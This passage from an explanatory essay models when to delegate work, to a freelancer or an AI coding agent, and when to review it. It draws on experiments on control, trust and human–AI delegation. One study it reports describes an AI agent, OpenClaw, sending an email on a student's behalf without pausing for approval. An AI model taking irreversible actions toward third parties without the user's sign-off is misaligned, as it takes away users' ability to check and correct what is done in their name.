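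The guarantee improves to half of the best result if all options cost the same to inspect. It weakens as consulting the agent becomes more expensive, and with a fee of a quarter of B, the rule guarantees only a quarter of the best result. When consultation is very expensive, a similar rule that compares the agent's proposal with the principal's own search guarantees about half, but the paper finds no general guarantee for fees in the middle. These are worst cases, and a principal who knows something about the agent's preferences may do much better. The result supports announcing a standard before asking for a proposal and inspecting whatever comes back.

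### When monitoring makes the work worse

In all these models, a delegate who expects a check behaves at least as well as he would have otherwise. But checks might make him behave worse, for several reasons. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole studied one of them, the loss of initiative. A subordinate who expects his superior to overrule him has less reason to look for good ideas.

The freelancer might spend 4 units of effort looking for a better design, with a 50 percent chance of finding one. Seeing his own design in use is worth 10 to him, so he looks. If the developer reviews his work closely and rejects half of his designs, he can expect only 2.5 from the search and gives up. If a new design would have been worth an extra 30 to her, and she would have accepted it had she not reviewed closely, she loses 15 on average. At a p of 0.9, that is about twice the 7.8 she gains from catching faults.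 She might never notice the loss, because the modules still work and she still finds errors in her reviews.

Delegates may also resent control. Falk and Kosfeld tested this in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). In their experiment, an agent chose how much to transfer to a principal, who could first impose a minimum. Most agents transferred less when the principal imposed one, although a purely selfish agent would transfer nothing without a minimum and exactly the minimum with one. Many of those who transferred less said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom to choose. Later experimenters who divided participants into two groups also found that control could reduce transfers.

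Whether a minimum benefits the principal depends on its size. Suppose selfish agents transfer only what they must, and the rest transfer 30 if left alone but only the minimum if controlled. A minimum of 10 then benefits the principal only if more than two thirds of agents are selfish, and a minimum of 20 only if more than one third are. A weak control can therefore be worse than a strong one or none, because it offends people without securing much. The experiment is less informative about code review, because the principals restricted what agents could choose and didn't inspect anything.

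In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (2002), Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues varied the monitoring of employees at a telephone call centre to test the "rational cheater" model, in which employees shirk whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. A significant fraction behaved this way, but a substantial proportion did not respond to the changes in monitoring. The difference was related to how employees felt the employer treated them in general. This resembles the inspection game's division between honest and dishonest freelancers, except that an employer may be able to change the proportions.

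A delegate can also respond by neglecting whatever the delegator doesn't check. *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* reports a field experiment in which researchers hired students to identify euro coins, and monitored and penalised only their mistakes. Monitoring improved the quality of the work only when the penalties were harsh, but it made the students substantially less punctual either way. It had no effect on theft, which about 10 percent of participants committed. A developer who fined a freelancer for every bug might get code with fewer bugs, but get it a week late.

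Problems of this kind influenced later versions of the theory. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), describes his move from models focused narrowly on pay for performance to models in which employees have several tasks and firms rely heavily on non-financial instruments.

### Adding the reaction to the decision rule

The developer can include all these reactions by letting p change when she monitors. If p is the chance of success without monitoring and p + Δ the chance with it, then

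monitored delegation − plain delegation = (1 − p)dW − m + Δ(V + L − dW)

The last term is new and equals 72Δ in the running example, so each percentage point of p that monitoring adds or removes is worth 0.72. The table shows how far p can fall before reviewing is no better than her best alternative.

| p without monitoring | Best alternative | Gain from reviewing if p stays the same | Fall in p that cancels the gain |
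|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | Write it herself | 10.6 | 14.7 points |
| 0.85 | Either | 14.2 | 19.7 points |
| 0.90 | Use it unread | 7.8 | 10.8 points |
| 0.95 | Use it unread | 1.4 | 1.9 points |

Resentment therefore matters most when the delegate is very good. If a freelancer succeeds 95 percent of the time, the developer has few failures to catch, so even a slight loss of goodwill outweighs the benefit of checking. At 85 percent, there are more failures to catch, so checking can be worthwhile even if it causes some resentment.

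When delegates react differently to monitoring, Δ is an average across them. Suppose 30 of every 100 freelancers are careless unless someone checks their work, and review raises their p from 0.7 to 0.95. Another 10 take offence at being checked, and their p falls from 0.95 to 0.7. The other 60 stay at 0.95. Reviewing raises the average p from 0.875 to 0.925 and is worth 79.6 to her, compared with 76 if nobody reacted.

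A check that corrects nothing can still be worthwhile if the delegate responds well to being monitored. A review that comes too late for any repair gains her 200Δ and costs 5, so it is better than using the code unread if it raises p by more than 2.5 percentage points. Lost initiative has to be counted separately, because a freelancer who stops looking for better designs lowers V and may leave p unchanged.

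### Whether pay and penalties move software

The experiments described here studied employees, students and other people, so they don't show whether software responds to monitoring and incentives. The theory doesn't show this either, because Holmstrom's agent dislikes effort and values money. If neither is true of a delegate, there is no incentive constraint to satisfy. The developer's coding agent doesn't receive the fee she pays, and the company that supplies it would pay any fine.

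That company may test its agent more thoroughly and improve later versions if it stands to lose a deposit for faulty work, as Tomašev and colleagues propose. This would raise p only when a new version is released, and a single customer's business may be too small to influence the company.

The agent's behaviour could still change if its instructions mention a review or a penalty, since a language model's output depends on the text it receives. Whether p would rise or fall has to be tested. Chen's puzzle games, in which language models paid coins to check a teammate, measured how models monitor others, so they don't show how models work when someone monitors them.

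The developer could test whether the agent does better work when it expects a review by giving it similar jobs with and without a notice that she will review the result, and grading them all the same way. She would need about 430 jobs in each condition to reliably detect a rise in p from 0.90 to 0.95. Until she has such evidence, it is safest to assume that Δ is zero and that reviews help only by catching faults.

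Using the inspection rate from the game would be a mistake under that assumption. Reviewing one module in eight is enough to keep a capable freelancer working, but with an agent whose p is 0.9 whatever she does, it would catch only a tenth of the faults. Delegating at that rate would be worth 71 to her, compared with 77.8 if she reviewed every module.

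## How people choose between doing, delegating and monitoring

The developer in the running example knows p, s and the costs, and she cares only about the result and the effort. Real delegators have to judge the delegate's ability and their own, and some like being in charge. Psychologists were studying such choices in simulated factories by the early 1990s.

### Trust compared with self-confidence

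Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, ran four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators could control parts of the plant by hand or leave them to automatic controllers. They rated their trust in the controllers, which corresponds roughly to p, and their confidence in their own manual control, which corresponds roughly to s. When doing a task and delegating it take about the same effort, the plain-delegation rule reduces to delegating if p is higher than s.

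The operators' choices followed their ratings quite closely. A statistical model that tracked trust and self-confidence over time, and allowed for each person's bias, accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 percent of the variance in the use of the three controllers. Another experiment replicated this result with different faults, and the biases matched people's general attitudes towards automation. Operators also monitored controllers more often when they distrusted them, as the spending formula implies they should. Lee and his supervisor, Neville Moray, published an article with the same title in 1994.

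A model can accurately predict people's choices even when those choices aren't sensible. An operator who wrongly distrusts an excellent controller, and so runs the plant by hand, behaves as the model predicts. To find out whether she chose well, an experimenter would have to compare her ratings with how well she and the controller perform.

Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, describe apparent mistakes in choosing between manual and automatic control. Operators took over by hand when faults made automatic control impossible. But when disturbances interfered with manual control, very few switched to the automation, even when manual control led to catastrophic failure. Switching on the automation took as many keystrokes as giving a manual command, so the effort of delegating can't explain this. The operators may have overestimated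 their own skill or preferred to stay in control, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

These results may also depend on how accustomed people are to automation. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a failed 2021 replication of a related 1996 pasteurisation experiment. The students in the replication used automatic control more than manual control, unlike the operators in the original.

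### Misjudging one's own ability

*Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022) found that people delegated badly to an AI because they misjudged their own ability, not because they were averse to the AI. An earlier version, *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019), describes two main experiments with 902 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.

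In the first experiment, 449 participants each classified 100 photographs by choosing from ten labels, earning 5 cents per correct answer. One group could delegate any photograph to an image-recognition program, which they knew was right 77 percent of the time, and earned the same 5 cents if it was right. This group never saw the program's answers, so they couldn't monitor it. To earn the most, they should have delegated every photograph that the program was more likely to classify correctly than they were.

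| Who classified the photographs | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the program | 74.0% |
| The program alone | 77.0% |
| The program, delegating to people | 87.0% |
| Ideal division of the work | 89.9% |

The difference between the first two rows was not statistically significant. The people who could delegate would have done better on average if they had delegated everything. Because the payoffs and the program's accuracy are known, this is direct evidence that they chose poorly, although the three extra correct answers would have earned each participant only 15 cents.

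Participants showed some judgement about the easier photographs, delegating them more often as they got harder. But once fewer than 70 percent of people could classify a photograph correctly, the delegation rate stayed between 17 and 19 percent, even for photographs that hardly anyone got right.

The second experiment tested why. Its 453 participants rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. One group delegated as it liked, and Fügener and colleagues advised a second group to delegate every photograph rated below 4. For a third group, the computer delegated those photographs automatically. The advice made people delegate much more, but it raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Automatic delegation raised accuracy by 2.7 points, to about the level of the program alone. People were therefore willing to delegate and could follow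 a sensible strategy, but they judged too unreliably which photographs they would get right for the strategy to help much.

Participants did have a rough sense of their own ability. In the group that chose freely, they got 43 percent of the photographs they kept for themselves right when their certainty was 1, and 87 percent when it was 4. An example shows why such a rough sense may help so little. Suppose a worker is sure to get the easy half of her photographs right and has a 50 percent chance on each of the others, while the program has a 77 percent chance on every photograph. If she can tell the two kinds apart perfectly and delegates only the hard ones, she and the program together get 88.5 percent right. If she sorts them by tossing a coin, they get 76 percent, which is worse than delegating everything. She has to sort more than 54 percent of them correctly to do better than delegating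 everything.

The program delegated well because its confidence was accurate. Its average confidence was 76.9 percent, and it was right 77 percent of the time. It delegated every photograph for which its confidence was below 71.7 percent, the average accuracy of people working alone. An overconfident program would have kept too many photographs for itself. Fügener and colleagues calculated the 87 percent figure afterwards by combining the program's answers with those of people who had classified all 100 photographs. The figure leaves out the cost of people's time, and an employer who had to pay for each human answer would want the program to delegate less.

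### Paying to keep control

People may keep a task even when they know the delegate is better at it. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) had participants bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Based on their own beliefs, participants would have maximized their expected earnings by betting on themselves in 56.4 percent of choices, but they did so in 64.9 percent. On average, they were willing to give up 8 to 15 percent of their expected earnings from the bets to keep control.

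The working-paper version, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), describes an experiment with 108 participants, mostly students. In the three main conditions, each participant looked at ten logic questions from her own quiz and ten from her partner's, for 15 seconds each. She estimated how likely she and her partner were to answer their own questions correctly. Then she made ten choices between receiving $20 if she got one of her questions right and receiving $20 if her partner got one of theirs right. Since both bets paid the same, attitudes to risk couldn't affect the choice.

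With accurate beliefs, participants would have bet on themselves half the time. If they had followed their stated beliefs, they would have done so 56.3 percent of the time, but they did so 59.9 percent of the time. About two thirds of the excess over half therefore came from overconfidence and one third from a preference for control. A fourth group of 22 people, who never stated probabilities, bet on themselves in 64.9 percent of choices. Owens and colleagues suspect that participants in the main conditions were embarrassed to choose the worse bet when their own estimates were on the screen.

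The preference for betting on oneself mattered mostly when the two bets were nearly equal. When participants' estimates of their chances of winning each bet were within ten percentage points of each other, they bet on themselves 65.8 percent of the time, compared with the 53.8 percent their estimates implied. When the estimates differed by more than 20 points, they almost always took the better bet. People also differed widely. By the stricter of two measures, 45 of the 69 participants with consistent choices gave up no chance of winning to keep control, 18 gave up an average of 15 percentage points to keep it, and six gave up some chance of winning to avoid it.

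In the previous experiment, control meant being paid for one's own answers. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013) instead measured how much people value making a decision themselves. The main sessions had 104 participants, and the control sessions had another 68. In each of ten games, a principal could keep the right to choose a project and an effort level, or delegate it to an agent. The effort level was the percentage chance that the project would succeed, and whoever chose it paid for it. The principal stated the minimum effort the agent would have to choose for her to delegate.

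In the first game, the principal received 100 points if the project failed, 220 if her preferred project succeeded, and 190 if the agent's succeeded. If she kept the decision, her best effort was 60, which cost her 36 points and left her with an average of 136. She would also average 136 by delegating to an agent who chose his own project and an effort of 40, because 100 + 0.4 × 90 = 136. A principal who cared only about her average payoff should therefore have required an effort of at least 40 before delegating. If she required 65, she would turn down delegation worth up to about 158 points to keep a decision worth 136.

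Some principals might have demanded more effort for other reasons, such as a dislike of risk. Bartling and colleagues therefore turned each principal's choices into two lotteries, one for keeping the decision and one for delegating it at the lowest effort she would accept. She later stated how much each lottery was worth to her, without being told where it came from. If principals placed no value on control itself, they should have valued the two lotteries equally. On average, they valued the delegation lottery 16.7 percent more, which implies that they had given up that much to keep the decision.

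Most participants valued control, and they paid more for it when the stakes were higher and when the agent's interests were closer to their own. The second finding is surprising if people want control mainly to protect themselves from an agent whose interests differ from theirs.

### Adding the preference to the rule

The developer can include a liking for control by adding a bonus, B, to the value of doing the task herself:

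self-performance = sV − (1 − s)L − k + B

If she always succeeds at the task, the two thresholds for delegating become

without reviews: 1 − (k − c − B) / (V + L)

with reviews: 1 − (k − c − m − B) / (V + L − dW)

The threshold above which she should use the code unread instead of reviewing it stays at 0.96, because she doesn't get the bonus either way.

| Bonus, B | Write it herself below | Use it unread above | Threshold without reviews |
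|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 25 | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.975 |

Writing the module herself is worth 60 to her without a bonus. If the percentages from the two experiments applied to that amount, B would be between about 5 and 10. This is only a rough guide because participants in both experiments gave up control to another person. People may feel differently about software, and the participants who classified photographs seemed willing to use it.

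A bonus of 10 raises the threshold without reviews by 5 percentage points and the threshold with reviews by 14. The value of delegating with a review changes more slowly with p, so the agent has to improve more to make up for the same bonus. If the bonus is above about 22, reviewing is never her best option.

Someone who gives up money for control isn't necessarily making a mistake, because the control may be worth more to them than the money. But when an employer is paying, that preference can leave the employer worse off. Suppose the agent's p is 0.75 and the developer's bonus is 10. Delegating with a review is worth 67, but she writes the module herself because that is worth 70 to her, including the bonus. Her employer, who pays for her time and receives the module, gets only 60, which is 7 less per job than if she had delegated with a review.

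The bonus also makes it harder to infer trust from behaviour. An observer who didn't know about it would see her write the module herself and conclude that she believed p was below 0.65. Owens and colleagues make the same point about studies that infer overconfidence from people's choices.

Reviewing may also satisfy some of the desire for control. If approving the module before it goes live is worth 3 to her in itself, the review effectively costs 2, and she should keep reviewing until p reaches 0.98. If approval is worth 5 or more, she should review every module, even if the agent never fails.

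### Wanting to approve what an agent does

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, studied this wish for approval in 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech. The students spent 25 to 30 minutes using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can edit files, run commands and send messages. They gave it five tasks, using made-up documents and a test email account. After each task, they answered one question per topic on a scale from 1 to 5.

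| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The wish to approve was higher than trust for the email and lower than trust for the internship recommendation. The gap between the two ratings means little in itself, because a 4 for trust isn't equivalent to a 4 for approval. Comparing each rating across tasks is more informative. The wish to approve was 2.15 points higher for the email than for the recommendation, while trust was only 0.85 points lower.

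This pattern is consistent with the decision rules. A student can ignore a bad recommendation, so she keeps the final say without an approval step. She can't take back an email once the agent has sent it, so a check is useful only beforehand. The students saw checking an assignment as a higher-stakes task, or at least the experimenters presented it that way, but the agent only identified the right file and didn't submit anything. A student could therefore trust the agent equally on both tasks and still want to approve only the email.

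All 20 students complained that the agent had sent the email without asking, even though many were satisfied with what it wrote. One said he had told it to send the email but still thought it should have stopped for a review. Pochampally and colleagues use the term *delegation regret* for a user's regret that the agent acted without permission, whether or not it made an error. Some of this may be a preference for control, but it is also reasonable to object to an unchecked email that turned out well, since the student couldn't have known beforehand that it would.

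The email task was the only one in which the agent contacted someone else. It also had the lowest rating for success, which could explain part of the drop in trust. Every student did the tasks in the same order. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say which feature of the task mattered most, and that students were reacting partly to the way this agent acted without showing a preview.

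The ratings are also stated preferences. The experimenters told the students to use the agent, so nobody chose between doing a task and delegating it. Approval also required no sacrifice from them. A student who rates approval a 5 might still switch it off after dozens of requests. In a screening survey of 64 students, only 6 percent preferred full delegation and 5 percent full manual control, while 42 percent were comfortable sharing control with the system. These answers don't show how much effort the students would put into their share of the control.

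### What users do when they have the choice

In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) recorded how 73 undergraduates did 16 tasks on a purpose-built website for managing posts and user accounts. The site's AI assistant could carry out the same operations as the buttons and forms. Twenty-five students could choose between the assistant and the ordinary controls, 25 had both but were told to rely on the assistant as much as possible, and 23 had no assistant.

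Dizon and colleagues expected people to use the assistant less for riskier operations, but found no clear sign of this. Users sent it an average of 0.39 messages per task when deleting something, 0.39 when looking something up, 0.35 when creating a record and 0.25 when updating one. The differences were not statistically significant (p-value = 0.086). Only 50 people had an assistant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The number of messages is also a crude measure of delegation, because one user may need three messages to delegate a job that another delegates in one.

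Use of the assistant varied much more between people than between tasks. Differences between participants accounted for about half the variance, and some of those told to rely on the assistant hardly used it. Dizon and colleagues suggest that a general tendency to trust machines might explain these differences, but they didn't measure trust.

The decision rules could produce the same pattern even if all users trusted the assistant equally. In Huang and colleagues' model, a small difference in skill or speed can move a worker from doing everything herself to delegating everything. If the tasks are similar and the users differ slightly, most of the variation will be between users. Choosing the faster method would also have saved little time. Tasks took an average of 46.6 seconds in the group told to use the assistant, 51.9 in the group with a free choice and 48.2 in the group without an assistant,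 and these differences weren't significant either. The assistant did reduce clicking, from an average of 10.0 clicks per task in the group without it to 5.7 in the group told to use it. When the two methods take about the same time, a slight dislike of clicking or of typing requests could determine which one a user chooses.

The two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on whether people are more careful with actions they can't undo. The students who used OpenClaw said they wanted to approve such actions, while the website's users delegated deletions about as readily as searches. But the OpenClaw scenario involved sending an email to another person, while the deleted records existed only for the experiment. The website also took users to the affected page after each successful operation, where they could see the result. They may have delegated the deletions and then checked them, which a count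 of messages doesn't measure.

Delegating a deletion freely may have been the right choice here, since a mistake would have harmed nobody. To judge that, an observer would need to know the assistant's error rate for deletions and the loss from a wrong deletion. Whether or not the choice was right, Dizon and colleagues recommend building previews, confirmations and ways to undo an action into the assistant, because designers can't count on users to hold back when an operation is risky.

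### Judging choices from a record of use

Logs from everyday work have an advantage over both kinds of study, because the stakes are real and people have had time to form habits. But a log usually shows only what someone chose, not what she believed or what would have happened if she had chosen differently.

A log of reviews alone doesn't show whether someone was right to stop reviewing. Suppose the developer reviewed every module from her agent in January and none in June. She was right to stop if the agent's p rose from 0.90 to 0.97 in the meantime, but if it stayed at 0.90, she now loses 7.8 per job. Similarly, the software reviewers whom He and colleagues followed may have commented on a smaller share of changes because the code was better or because they had less time to read it.

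Counting approvals can also mislead when people change how they monitor. Suppose the developer first approves each of a job's 20 steps, at a cost of 0.5 per step, and catches 90 percent of faults. Later she lets the agent run, watches its progress and interrupts when something looks wrong, which costs 5 per job and catches 80 percent. At a p of 0.9, approving every step gains her 4.4 per job over using the code unread, and watching gains her 7.8. She is monitoring more efficiently, even though her approvals have fallen to zero and her interruptions have risen.

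Someone could check whether she was right to stop reviewing altogether by auditing a random sample of the modules she used unread. About 70 modules would usually be enough to tell a 3 percent failure rate from a 10 percent one, because the audit would find about two faulty modules at 3 percent and seven at 10 percent. Reviewing is worthwhile for her only if more than 3.9 percent of modules are faulty, so finding seven would be good evidence that she had stopped too soon.
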